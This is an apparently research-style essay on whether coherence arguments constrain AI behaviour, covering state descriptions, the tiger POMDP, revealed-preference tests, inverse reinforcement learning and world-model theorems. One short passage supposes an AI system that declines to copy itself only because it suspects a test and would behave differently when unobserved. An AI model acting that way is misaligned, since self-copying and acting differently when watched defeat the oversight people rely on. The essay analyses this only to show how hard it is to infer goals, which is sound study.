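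Ngo had discussed the same problem five years earlier in a footnote to *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. If physics is reversible, the complete state of the world after a thousand years does show whether the book in his example was read in every one of those years. Ngo set this objection aside, partly because he didn't think our expectations about advanced AI should depend on such low-level features of physics, and partly because, if the objection is correct, preferences over states are compatible with any behaviour, just as preferences over trajectories are.

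The second reason is especially strong because every policy is coherent when states are described in full detail. To rule out any policy, defenders of the coherence argument have to leave some details out and explain why the agent's values ignore those details too.

Two other participants in the discussion under the toy theorem disagreed about whether paths merge. One thought that they merge only in our descriptions of the world. The other objected that very different algorithms can compute the same function. The first replied that a function is an abstraction and so belongs to the description. Landauer's principle supports the first participant, since a slow algorithm and a fast one will generally heat the room differently even if they print the same answer. Still, people who run a program usually care about the answer and not about its effect on the air in the room.

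### Choosing what to ignore

Coherence can rule out behaviour in the physical world only if we use a coarse-graining, which treats many detailed states as one when they agree in chosen features. For the toy theorem to apply, those features and the agent's action must together determine the features' values at the next step. Rovelli similarly requires that the variables physicists call macroscopic allow approximate predictions without using any other variables.

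On the ring, the position alone meets this requirement, but so does the position plus a record of whether the agent has just moved. The theorem excludes nothing under the second description. We need a further reason to prefer one description to the other.

Byrnes's remark about what anyone can measure suggests treating states as the same if no instrument can tell them apart, which is a criterion we can check. But instruments improve, and an infrared camera that detects whether the agent has just moved would be enough to make all 27 policies coherent. More capable agents can usually measure more, so coarse-graining by measurement would make coherence least restrictive for very advanced AI, the kind of agent people most want to predict. Small differences that nobody can measure may also grow into large ones, in which case the measurable features no longer determine what happens next and the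 model has to include chance.

Another possibility is to keep only the features that people care about, which makes the theorem informative again because hardly anyone cares about individual molecules. But, as Ngo objected, no theorem requires an agent to classify outcomes the way humans do. The commenter who raised the problem of paths similarly granted that utility maximisers that care about the resources we care about may well be frightening, but said that someone still has to show that a superintelligence would be one of them.

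Wentworth said he would once have answered that people will train AI systems to use such resources efficiently, because people care about these resources and can easily measure their use. He still thought this was correct. It is plausible, but it is a prediction about training. Wentworth had come to prefer the argument about optimisation at a distance, which requires only a notion of space and time. He rejected the commenter's claim that we can redescribe any short-sighted agent as a long-term planner and vice versa.

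Each is right about a different description of the world. No preference about the final state will explain an agent that always moves forward on its last turn if the state of the ring is only the position, but such a preference always exists if the state includes a permanent record. In a world with reversible dynamics, wanting to keep one's finger still today is equivalent to wanting the world to be in one of a certain set of states in 2050. So requiring an agent's goals to be about the distant future restricts them only after we decide which details of the distant state to ignore.

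Byrnes suggested saying directly that AI systems are dangerous if they act on preferences about the distant future, and then discussing whether people are likely to build such systems. This approach no longer tries to derive the danger from coherence.

### Short descriptions

A third way to choose is by simplicity. The preference about molecules seems unnatural partly because it takes so long to write down, while "the agent is at position 0" is short. The description length of something is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Zurek (1989), in *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*, used this idea to measure disorder. He proposed that physical entropy is the information we lack about a system plus the description length of what we know about it. When we measure a gas more precisely, we lack less information, but what we know takes longer to describe. A record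 scattered among air molecules is therefore hard to describe however closely we look.

One difficulty is that description length depends on the programming language. dxu, a pseudonymous participant in the same discussion, replied that this matters less than it seems. Putting a fixed translator in front of a program converts it from one language to another, so description lengths in the two languages can differ by at most the translator's length. The translator could in principle be enormous, but no physical system could implement a language that required such a translator. dxu concluded that the same goals would count as natural in virtually all the remaining languages.

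The commenter objected that two languages can assign very different probabilities even when the translator between them is short. If each additional bit makes a hypothesis half as probable, as is usual in this approach, a translator of 1,000 bits (125 bytes, less than a short paragraph of text) can change a probability by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. A goal that is simple in one language can therefore be much more complex in another, even if both languages are easy to build.

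dxu also estimated that if we restate a rule of conduct as a goal about entire histories of the universe, its description will probably need about 2 to the power of 10⁸⁰ bits. The commenter doubted that it would take anywhere near that much to specify a system that already exists. This seems right. A number of that size is what we would need for a table that lists a separate value for every possible arrangement of 10⁸⁰ bits. But a rule that a physical agent actually follows must fit inside the agent. We could describe the agent's body and give a history full marks if the agent in it always does what that body would do. This would be a long description, but far shorter than the table.

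Even Byrnes's preference about molecules has a fairly short description. We can write a program that runs the laws of physics backwards and checks whether the finger moved, so we don't have to list the acceptable speeds one by one. The program needs the laws of physics and a definition of the finger, and neither takes an astronomical amount of text. The program is absurd because it would take so long to run.

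We could therefore require a goal to be quick to evaluate as well as short. That would rule out the program that runs physics backwards, but it wouldn't make the person who never uses her finger count as incoherent. Whether she has used it so far is short to state and easy to check, and recording it adds only one bit to the state. Her goal is about history, so even if we prefer simple goals, we have no reason to expect them to be only about the final state.

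### Coherence and waste heat

Thermodynamics might offer a way to recognise incoherence without first deciding what an agent's values may depend on. In a comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Matt Dellago conjectured that coherence overlaps substantially with thermodynamic efficiency. On this view, incoherent choices should lead to backtracking, repeated work and waste heat, which a coherent agent would mostly avoid. In October 2025 Wentworth agreed that the toy theorem is a simple version of this idea and said more realistic theorems would be worth looking for.

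Dellago's *Coherence as Purpose*, a short note labelled "riffing", suggests a way to measure coherence without knowing a system's goals. We choose a boundary and a period of time and record how much energy goes in. Energy counts towards coherence if it leaves as useful work, remains stored in forms such as charged batteries, or is heat above the temperature of the surroundings. The rest counts as loss. Dellago later added, after a conversation with a physicist, that this amounts to asking how slowly a system produces entropy, and asked readers for counterexamples.

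The ring provides one, at least in the ideal case without friction. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in any of the three positions. If it always moves forward, the three positions lead to three different ones, so the new position determines the old one. Nothing has to be erased, and the minimum heat is kT ln(3/3) = 0. The same is true of the other five policies that the toy theorem excludes as incoherent, because the excluded policies are exactly those that take the three positions to three different ones. An agent that always goes to position 0 is coherent but less efficient by this measure, because it takes three positions to one and must release at least kT ln 3 of heat if it keeps no record of where it started.

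Bennett's account of merging makes the comparison more even. When the starting position is random, the coherent agent's release of heat can be reversible, because the uncertainty about its position moves into the surroundings and total entropy need not rise. If we count entropy production instead of heat, both agents can have a total of zero, so this measure doesn't distinguish them either.

Bennett also describes idealised "ballistic" computers, which run at a constant speed without losing energy. They must be isolated from their surroundings, and they can't merge paths. An agent built like this could circle the ring forever without losing energy, but it could not go to position 0 from every starting point without keeping a record of where it had been.

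Real machines use energy far above these limits. A taxi burns much more energy driving in a circle than the minimum needed to erase a record of where it has been, so in practice going in circles does produce extra waste heat. This counts as incoherence only if we assume that the passenger would rather have saved the fuel, since a passenger who enjoys the ride may be using the fuel as efficiently as anyone can.

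## A world the agent sees only in part

Real agents never see the whole state of the world, so they have to act on what they believe about it. If we know what an agent should believe given what it has observed, coherence rules out some policies that we could always explain in a fully observed world by rewarding the right actions. But if we don't know its beliefs, we can choose them to fit its behaviour, and coherence then rules out almost nothing unless we can watch the agent in several related situations.

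### Listening for a tiger

A partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP) has states, actions and rewards like any MDP, but the states are hidden from the agent. After each action the agent receives an observation, whose probability depends on the action and the new state. In the best-known example, from Kaelbling et al. (1998), an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other, each arrangement being equally likely. The agent gains 10 points for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. It can also listen, losing 1 point each time. It then hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 85%, and from the other side otherwise. After the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

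The agent's belief state is the probability it should give to each hidden state after all its observations and actions so far. If its belief is *b*, and it takes action *a* and then observes *o*, Bayes's rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the probability of each new state before the observation. *O* is the probability of the observation in that state, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so after one growl from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 85%. After a second growl from the left, it is 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%.

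| Growls so far | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected points from opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | −45 |
| One from the left | 85% | −6.5 |
| Two from the left | 97% | +6.7 |
| One from each side | 50% | −45 |

After one growl the agent is probably right about where the tiger is, but opening a door is still a bad bet. Kaelbling et al. calculated that the best plan in an endless game with discounting is to keep listening until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. With this plan, the agent listens about 2.7 times per game and earns about 4 points on average. It only needs to remember which side is ahead and by how many growls.

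A belief state contains everything in the history that could help the agent, so we can treat beliefs as the states of a new, fully observed MDP, the *belief MDP*. The reward for an action is then its average reward under the current belief. The agent can't increase this reward through wishful thinking, because the update formula determines its beliefs. Kaelbling et al. admit that the definition still looks strange, since the agent seems to be rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state. Ngo mentions the belief MDP in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* as a way to count an agent's memories as part of the state, but he prefers to talk about POMDPs, partly because it makes more sense there to ask what happens after the agent dies.

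### What someone who can see the tiger would conclude

Suppose an observer can see behind the doors but doesn't know what the agent hears. With the tiger on the left, she sees the agent listen for a while and then usually open the right-hand door. About three times in a hundred, it opens the left-hand door. If she models this as a fully observed world, the agent listens, opens the left door and opens the right door all in the same state, so the three actions must be equally good. She would conclude that the agent doesn't care whether it finds the prize or the tiger. She would also see it repeatedly lose a point for listening, which changes nothing she can see, much as the pizza customer paid a cent to end up with the slice she started with.

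The proof of the toy theorem fails for the same reason. It works backwards from the end and gives each state at each time a single value, the best result still within reach. The state "the tiger is on the left" has no such value, because the result also depends on what the agent has heard. An agent that has heard two growls from the left is about to gain 10 points, while one that has misheard two from the right is about to lose 100. When an agent makes opposite choices between two states A and B, we therefore cannot infer that V(A, t) equals V(B, t), and the proof has no equality to carry forward to the final states.

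Each belief has a well-defined value, so we can still work backwards through the belief MDP. But an action now leads to different beliefs depending on what the agent observes, so we have to compare average values. We can't do that using only arrows that show which final states the agent prefers.

### Agents with too little memory

In a fully observed world, an agent that randomises between two actions can be optimal only if both are equally good. This isn't true of an agent that acts only on its latest observation. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) shows this with several examples. In one, all the hidden states look the same, and each has one matching action. If the agent picks that action, it earns a point and moves to a random state. Otherwise, it loses a point and stays where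 it is.

With two states, an agent without memory that always picks the same action eventually gets stuck in the wrong state and then loses a point at every step. If it tosses a coin each time, it is right half the time and breaks even on average. An agent that remembers its last action can do better by alternating. Its next action is certain to be right after a mistake and has an even chance of being right after a success, so it is right two-thirds of the time and gains a third of a point per step on average. For the agent without memory, tossing a coin is strictly better than either fixed action, so an observer would be wrong to take the coin-tossing as a sign of indifference.

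Montúfar and colleagues explain the difference geometrically. In an MDP, the long-run frequencies of state–action pairs that an agent can achieve form a convex shape whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Average reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so it always reaches its maximum at a corner. An agent that can't tell some states apart can reach only part of this shape. That part is generally not convex, and the agent may have to randomise to reach its best point. How much randomness the agent needs depends on how many of its observations are ambiguous, whatever the rewards.

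In the tiger game, an agent that acts only on the latest growl should never open a door, because opening one after a single growl loses 6.5 points on average, while listening loses 1. An observer who didn't know about the agent's poor memory might wrongly conclude that it didn't want the prize.

More memory does not remove every difficulty. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, point out that computing optimal policies for POMDPs is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. Limiting the agent's memory makes the problem solvable but may make the policy worse. So we shouldn't expect even a very advanced AI system to be exactly optimal in every partially observed world, and a realistic test of coherence has to allow for errors or memory limits.

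### Policies that no values can explain

Suppose the observer does know everything the agent has heard, how accurate the growls are and what the agent should believe at the start. She also assumes that it values only the final state, with a utility *u(x)* for each final state *x*. After any history *h*, the agent could go on with its policy π or switch to some other plan σ for the remaining steps. Its policy is optimal exactly when, for every history that can occur and every alternative plan,

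Σ [P(x | h, π) − P(x | h, σ)] · u(x) ≥ 0

The observer can calculate the probabilities from her model, so each condition is a linear inequality in the unknown utilities. The toy theorem's requirement that the utilities not all be equal is too weak here. If the game ended as soon as the agent opened a door, for example, a utility that depended only on the tiger's location would make every policy optimal, because the agent could not move the tiger. We should require that the agent's choice affect its expected utility after at least one history.

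Suitable utilities always exist in a world where paths never merge. Here, although histories never repeat, the inequalities can conflict when many histories lead to the same few final states. In a shorter game, for example, the agent hears two growls without penalty and must then open a door, which ends the game. There are four possible histories and two doors, so there are 2⁴ = 16 deterministic policies. One of them opens the right-hand door after two matching growls, whichever side they come from, and the left-hand door after mixed growls.

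Suppose the final state includes both the tiger's position and the door the agent opened. Let D(*b*) be the advantage of opening the right-hand door over the left-hand one when the tiger is on the left with probability *b*. D(*b*) is a weighted average of two fixed numbers, the advantage when the tiger is on the left and the advantage when it is on the right, so its graph is a straight line. For the policy to be optimal, D(0.97) and D(0.03) must be at least zero, and D(0.5) must be at most zero. Since 0.5 is halfway between 0.03 and 0.97, D(0.5) is the average of the other two, so all three must be zero. The policy is therefore incoherent, because it is optimal only if it never matters which door the agent opens.

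Histories can also share a belief. A left growl followed by a right one leaves the agent at 50%, and so does the reverse. If it opens different doors in these two cases, the doors must be equally good at 50%, just as opposite choices in the toy theorem imply equal values. The number of policies that coherence rules out again depends on what the final state includes:

| What the final state includes | Policies excluded, out of 16 |
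|---|---|
| Whether the agent found the prize or the tiger | 8 |
| The tiger's position and the door opened | 6 |
| The tiger's position, the door opened and both growls | 0 |

The middle row is surprising because utility there can depend in any way on the hidden state and the action, which in a fully observed world would be enough to make any deterministic policy optimal. It isn't enough here because the agent chooses based on the growls, and the utility can't depend on them. To apply Shah's construction, we would have to reward the agent for opening a particular door after particular growls, as the last row allows.

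The endless game has similar restrictions, even with a reward at every step. Suppose an agent opens the right-hand door when it is 60% sure that the tiger is on the left, listens when it is 80% sure, and opens the door again when it is 99% sure. The value of opening the door is a straight line in the agent's belief. The value of listening is a convex curve, meaning one that never bends downwards, because the best achievable value in a POMDP is a convex function of belief, as Kaelbling et al. show. If opening the door is optimal at 60% and 99%, the line is at least as high as the curve at both points, and therefore everywhere in between. So no rewards based on the tiger's position and the agent's action can make listening strictly better at 80%.

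### Choosing beliefs to fit the behaviour

These results assume that the observer knows what the agent should believe. Suppose instead she knows that it wants the prize and not the tiger, but doesn't know its initial belief or how it interprets growls. All 16 policies in the short game are then coherent. An agent that always opens the right-hand door may have been nearly certain from the start that the tiger was on the left. The agent that treats both kinds of matching growls alike may think that matching growls mean the tiger is on the left and mixed growls mean it is on the right.

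The same method works for any policy in this game. The observer assigns each history a belief that makes the agent's choice the best one. Bayes's rule requires only that these beliefs average out to the agent's initial belief when each is weighted by how likely the agent thinks its history is. The observer can choose that initial belief too.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove a much more general result in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. Suppose we know how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. We interpret the system by choosing the world it supposedly believes it is in and a goal, which is an event that may or may not happen at each step. The system counts as rational under that interpretation if no other behaviour would give the event a higher chance of happening at least once. Every system is rational under at least one interpretation, although that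 interpretation may be trivial. A system is the *only* optimal one under some interpretation exactly when it is deterministic. In a world that keeps complete records, we could explain any deterministic policy by choosing values, and here we can choose the world as well.

They also found that such a reading is guaranteed to keep fitting as the system acts if the theorist updates the system's beliefs on what it has observed and, oddly, on the assumption that it has not yet reached its goal, even if it has. This is because nothing the system does after reaching its goal can affect its success, so its choices matter only if it has not yet succeeded.

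This freedom makes it hard in practice to infer an AI system's goals from its behavior. A system that passes up an easy chance to copy itself to another computer may not have the goal of copying itself, or it may believe that the chance is a test. Both explanations fit the observation, but they predict very different behavior when the system is sure that nobody is watching.

### Reading a machine as an agent

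We might hope to settle what an agent believes by looking inside it. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, consider a machine that receives inputs and whose internal state determines its output. To interpret it as solving a particular POMDP, we assign to each internal state a belief about the hidden state of that POMDP. The interpretation has to satisfy two conditions:

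- When an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one that Bayes's rule gives.
- The machine's output in each internal state must be an optimal action for the belief assigned to it.

A simple counter can play the tiger game. It adds 1 for a growl from the left and subtracts 1 for a growl from the right. It opens the right-hand door at 2 and the left-hand door at −2, then resets to 0. The counter doesn't store any probabilities, but both conditions hold if we interpret its values from −2 to 2 as beliefs of 3%, 15%, 50%, 85% and 97% that the tiger is on the left.

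A machine that stores only the latest growl fails the first condition. Its internal state is the same after one left growl as after two, although the second should raise the probability that the tiger is on the left. But the machine meets the condition for a different POMDP, in which the tiger moves to a random door before every growl, so earlier growls are useless. With suitable rewards, its behaviour is optimal there.

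Biehl and Virgo require an interpretation to be consistent, but not correct. The hidden states need not exist outside the interpretation, and the machine never observes the rewards, so one machine can have several interpretations. The counter fits the usual tiger game, but it also fits a game in which growls are only 80% accurate and the penalty for meeting the tiger is 50 points instead of 100. In the second game, its five values stand for beliefs of 6%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 94%. In both games, if future rewards are discounted only slightly, it is best to open a door at a lead of two. Even someone who knew exactly how the counter works couldn't tell from that alone which of these beliefs and rewards to attribute to it.

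If we may choose any POMDP, the test excludes very little. For any machine whose present state and input determine its next state, we can invent a world whose hidden state always matches the machine's internal state and which rewards whatever output the machine produces in that state. The machine can then be certain of the hidden state, and everything it does is optimal. This is Shah's construction with the machine's memory in place of the history. Biehl and Virgo's conditions are informative only when we have a reason to consider a particular POMDP or a limited range of them.

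Another limitation is that Biehl and Virgo's definition requires exact Bayesian updating, so a machine whose internal states track the right beliefs closely but not perfectly would not qualify.

### Tests that don't require knowing what the agent saw

Economists can test for coherence without seeing an agent's observations. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2015) ask which apparent mistakes could come from someone who finds information costly and decides how much of it to gather. Like the observer who sees only the tiger, their observer knows how often the agent picks each option in each true state of the world, for each decision problem. In the basic version, she also knows the initial probabilities and the value of every result, but not what the agent learned or the cost of learning it.

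The first condition is *no improving action switches*. For every action *a* that the agent sometimes takes, and every available alternative *b*,

Σ r(s | a) · u(a, s) ≥ Σ r(s | a) · u(b, s)

Here *r(s | a)* is the fraction of times the true state was *s* when the agent took action *a*. If the inequality fails, the agent would have done better by always taking *b* instead of *a*. The tiger agent passes. When it opens the right-hand door, the tiger is on the left 97% of the time, so it gains 6.7 points on average, whereas opening the other door would lose about 97. The occasional encounters with the tiger that looked like indifference are errors we would expect. But suppose the agent could also walk away for 0 points. If it opened doors with only 85% accuracy, it would fail, because it would lose 6.5 points on average each time it opened a door instead of walking away.

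The second condition, *no improving attention cycles*, requires that the agent could not raise its total payoff across several decision problems by swapping what it learned in one with what it learned in another. For example, suppose an agent must open a door in two versions of the tiger game. It finds the prize 85% of the time when the tiger's penalty is 100 points, and 97% of the time when the penalty is 10. It averages −6.5 points in the first game and 9.4 in the second, for a total of 2.9. With the two accuracies swapped, it would average 6.7 and 7, for a total of 13.7. The swap would not change the total cost of information, so no such cost can explain why the agent was more careful when less was at stake.

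In an example from Caplin and Dean's 2014 working paper, a person chooses correctly two-thirds of the time in one problem and three-quarters of the time in another with lower stakes. Swapping the information between the two problems would raise the total payoff only from 17.5 to about 17.9, but even this small gain means that no cost of information can explain the choices.

Caplin and Dean prove that some cost of information makes the behaviour optimal if and only if the data satisfy both conditions. The same conditions apply if the agent gathers information step by step and decides after each step whether to continue, like the agent that listens for the tiger. The observer doesn't have to see these steps.

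Even if the observer doesn't know the initial probabilities or the utilities, the conditions still exclude some behaviour. Suppose one of two boxes contains a good prize and the other a worse one, and the state of the world determines which is which. A person choosing between them always takes box 1. When someone adds a third box that always contains the good prize, she ignores it and always takes whichever of the first two boxes has the good prize. This shows that she prefers the good prize and loses nothing by finding out where it is, since she could have taken the third box without looking. She should therefore have found the good prize in the first problem too. The argument assumes that she values the prizes in the same way in both problems and that getting information takes the same effort in both. If utilities could depend on which boxes were available, we could explain her behaviour.

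These tests need many repetitions under the same conditions. Caplin and Dean had students at New York University decide whether a screen of 100 balls contained 49 or 51 red ones, and repeated each problem 50 times. The students were more accurate when the reward was higher, as the theory predicts.

### From testing people to recovering an agent's costs

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping Time Problems*, turned these conditions into a method for inverse reinforcement learning. They study agents that incur a penalty for gathering noisy evidence and decide when to stop and choose an option. The observer sees only the true state and the final choice, not the evidence, its accuracy or how long the agent waited. She needs data from at least two environments with different penalties for the final choices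 but the same evidence and the same penalties for gathering it. If the two conditions hold, the method returns a set of penalties that fit the agent's choices equally well. Adding more environments narrows this set.

Earlier methods for POMDPs, by Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim, usually assumed that the agent was optimal and checked its policy against a limited number of small changes. As Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy explain, a POMDP has infinitely many policies, so passing those checks is necessary for optimality but doesn't prove it. Their own conditions are sufficient only because they use a weaker standard of optimality, under which the agent must do at least as well in each environment as it would have done with the strategies it used in the others. An agent that listened for too long in every version of the tiger game could still pass, because the observer could suppose that listening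 carried only a small penalty.

### Whether a coherence theorem for POMDPs exists

No coherence theorem published in 2025 or 2026 appears to do for POMDPs what the toy theorem does for fully observed worlds. Such a theorem would describe which policies fit some combination of probabilities and non-trivial end-state values, using only the agent's observations and actions. The linear inequalities already identify these policies when the probabilities are known, but if we can choose the probabilities freely, McGregor and colleagues' result suggests that nearly all policies will fit. An informative theorem would need to restrict the agent's beliefs without fixing them completely, and it isn't obvious what would justify the restriction.

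The closest result is in de Oliveira and Lamba's *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, first circulated as a draft in 2019. They consider an observer who knows an agent's utility function and sees a sequence of its actions, but doesn't know what information the agent received along the way. They prove that no information could justify the actions if and only if one can show, with a single argument, that some other way of acting would have left the agent better off, whatever it knew.

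For example, a traveller buys a non-refundable train ticket for $50 on Monday, although she knows that the same ticket, valid only from Wednesday, will cost $30 on Tuesday. Even if she doesn't yet know whether she will travel, waiting a day would have saved her at least $20, whatever she learned. An observer can therefore call her purchase a mistake without knowing what she believed about the trip. This example comes closer than the toy theorem to the original idea that incoherent agents harm themselves. However, the observer must already know that the traveller wants to keep her money, so we can't use this reasoning to learn what an unfamiliar AI system wants.

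Observing several agents that learn from the same information also limits the explanations, because the observer can't explain each agent's change of mind by news that only that agent received. *Dynamic Choice and Common Learning* (Deb and Renou, 2021) characterises which choices such a group could make in a world with two possible states, when the observer knows neither the agents' preferences nor anything about what they learn.

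Other recent work on POMDPs assumes that the agent performs well, rather than that its choices are consistent. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav show that an agent optimal for a rich enough range of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations, provided it can repeatedly start again.

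## What success forces an agent to represent

Coherence theorems concern whether any values fit an agent's choices. We can also assume that an agent succeeds at goals someone else chooses, and ask what its choices reveal about its knowledge of the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent does nearly as well as possible at many such goals in a fully observed world, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the probability of every transition, to within a known error.

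Richens and colleagues use an agent's policy and goal to find a model of its world, whereas inverse reinforcement learning uses the policy and the model to find the goal.

### A bet on ten taxi rides

The world in the theorem has finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other. At each time step, the agent picks an action based on its history and its goal. A simple goal is to reach a certain state now, at the next time step or eventually. A harder goal lists several simple goals to achieve in order, or lets the agent choose between several such lists. A goal's depth is the number of simple goals in its longest list. Richens and colleagues assume that, for every goal up to some depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is called the failure rate. If the best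 possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 10%, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Suppose the taxis become unreliable, so that a ride from San Francisco reaches Berkeley with probability 70% and otherwise ends in San Jose. To find out whether the passenger knows this, we ask her to take ten rides from San Francisco, going back there after each one, and to bet beforehand on how many will reach Berkeley. Her opening move is her bet. If she stays where she is, she wins if at most *k* rides reach Berkeley. If she rides, she wins if more than *k* do. The opening move doesn't count as one of the ten rides. We repeat the question for each value of *k*, and the binomial distribution gives her chances of winning:

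| *k* | Chance that at most *k* rides reach Berkeley | Chance that more than *k* do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

An optimal passenger makes the higher bet up to *k* = 6 and the lower bet from *k* = 7. An observer can tell from this alone that the chance of reaching Berkeley is between about 64% and 74%, because the passenger would have switched at a different point if the chance were outside that range.

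An observer learns less from a less reliable passenger. If δ is 50%, she may bet either way at *k* = 6 and *k* = 7, because the worse bet is still more than half as good as the better one. But she has to bet correctly at *k* = 5 and *k* = 8, so an observer who uses her switching point as an estimate will get 60%, 70% or 80%.

For *N* rides and a true probability *p*, the estimate is off by at most

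√( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) )

With 1,000 rides, this is 1.4 percentage points for an optimal passenger and only 4.6 points for one who does a tenth as well as possible. An agent that can handle very long goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it often fails.

Success at shorter goals requires less accurate knowledge, especially of rare events. If a taxi breaks down on 1% of rides, an optimal passenger will bet on no breakdowns in ten rides, but she would make the same bet if it broke down on 6%. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step need not have a model at all, because it only has to know which action is more likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

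The theorem doesn't show that an agent plans with its model or stores it in a recognisable form. The policy could be an enormous table with an action for every goal and history, with the information about the world spread across its entries.

### How well the agent has to do

Keeping the same failure rate for every goal up to a large depth is hard. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any failure rate below 100%, an imperfect deterministic agent without memory does worse on some goal, perhaps a very long one. Small weaknesses can compound, so an agent that is 99% as likely as the best agent to succeed at each step is only 0.7% as likely to get through 500 steps in a row.

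Richens and colleagues tested agents that violate their assumption. They trained the agents on records of random movement through a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the agents did well on average, and the average error in the reconstructed probabilities still fell in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents mastered goals of greater depth *n*.

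*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a proof for this case. The proof requires only a low average loss across all the bets, and it allows the agent to choose at random. It relies on lopsided bets, where the wrong choice is much less likely to win. At *k* = 5, betting wrongly cuts the passenger's chance of winning from 85% to 15%. If her overall chance is within 1% of the best, she bets wrongly at most about 1.2% of the time. The guarantee is also an average, so she may still be badly wrong about a few transitions.

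Randomness can hide what an agent knows. An agent that settles every bet by tossing a coin wins half the time, so it always does at least half as well as the best possible agent, but its choices reveal nothing about what it knows. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, therefore assumes a failure rate below 50% for agents that randomise, and proves that the error then shrinks to zero as the goals get longer.

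Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough for deterministic agents. A bet on ten rides covers 1,024 possible sequences of results. In a simpler bet, the passenger chooses between only two outcomes, a single ride that misses Berkeley or several rides in a row that reach it. The chance of a single miss is 30%. Three successes in a row are more likely, at 34%, but four are less likely, at 24%. A passenger who picks the likelier outcome each time reveals that the chance of reaching Berkeley is between 68% and 72%.

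Because real agents are better at some tasks than others, Lu and colleagues test one transition at a time. This makes sense if success depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website. In their version, the passenger chooses between *exactly* 6 and *exactly* 7 successful rides, then between 7 and 8, and so on. If she prefers 7 both times, the chance of success is between 7/11 and 8/11 (about 64% and 73%). For an optimal agent, the error falls in proportion to 1/*n*. For an imperfect one, part of the error bound doesn't shrink with longer goals, because neighbouring totals become almost equally likely when there are many rides.

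The procedure also takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices agree with it. It can therefore certify that an agent understands something we have already measured, but we can't use it to learn about what we haven't measured. For transitions that fail the check, a model that fits the agent's behaviour can still be wrong about the world.

Nayebi proves that an agent can bet perfectly on what each action will do without knowing what a different action would have done on the same occasion. Suppose a machine has a lamp and two buttons, and a hidden coin toss decides which buttons, if any, light the lamp. On one machine, either button lights it after heads and neither does after tails. On another, the left button lights it after heads and the right button after tails. Each button works half the time on both machines, so an agent can bet equally well without knowing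 which machine it has. But if the left button has just lit the lamp, the right one would also have lit it on the first machine and not on the second.

### Winning without knowing it

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must represent if it sees only part of its world. Two answers from 2026 seem to conflict. According to Cifuentes, a sufficiently capable agent reveals the true transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it, but Nayebi says that success in a partially observed world doesn't in general reveal the hidden dynamics.

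Suppose the passenger wears a blindfold and can't tell which city she is in. After her opening bet, she tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to stay or ride. There is no deadline, so she will eventually have ridden from San Francisco ten times, although she won't know when. A referee who can see counts how many of those rides reached Berkeley and decides whether she has won, though she may never find out. Each ride still has a 70% chance of success, so her odds are the same as those of a passenger who can see. She has to know roughly what that chance is to make the better bet for every *k*, but after betting she can move at random.

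In Cifuentes's proof, the goals refer to the true states of the world, and the agent only has to reason well about its first move. The proof assumes unlimited time, and Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow agents were penalized.

Nayebi instead uses bets on what the agent will observe. Everything looks the same to the blindfolded passenger, so she can win every such bet whether the taxis reach Berkeley 70% of the time or 20%. We can't tell from her success which of these worlds she is in. Cifuentes agrees that an agent would not need to know the hidden probabilities if its goals concerned only observations. The two results are therefore compatible, and Nayebi's claim about hidden dynamics holds for such goals.

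Both kinds of goal occur in practice. A program that grades an AI system's code may run tests the system never sees, much like the referee. But Cifuentes's theorem doesn't show how an agent could get the knowledge it needs. The passenger can't learn the odds by riding around blindfolded. Someone has to tell her the odds, or at least which bets she has won.

### What the agent must remember

In the tiger game, an agent that has heard one growl from the left should give the next growl about a 75% chance of coming from the left. After two growls from the left, the chance is 83%. If the agent can only bet on left or right, it will bet on left in both cases, so an observer can't distinguish the two beliefs. Nayebi proves that such bets don't in general reveal the probabilities, even if the agent is optimal.

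A better test lets the agent choose between betting that the next growl will come from the left and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. An optimal agent prefers the bet to seven of them after one growl from the left, and to eight of them after two. This gives probability estimates of 70% and 80%, both within five points of the true values. Economists use a similar method to measure utilities, but here we know what winning is worth and want to find the probability.

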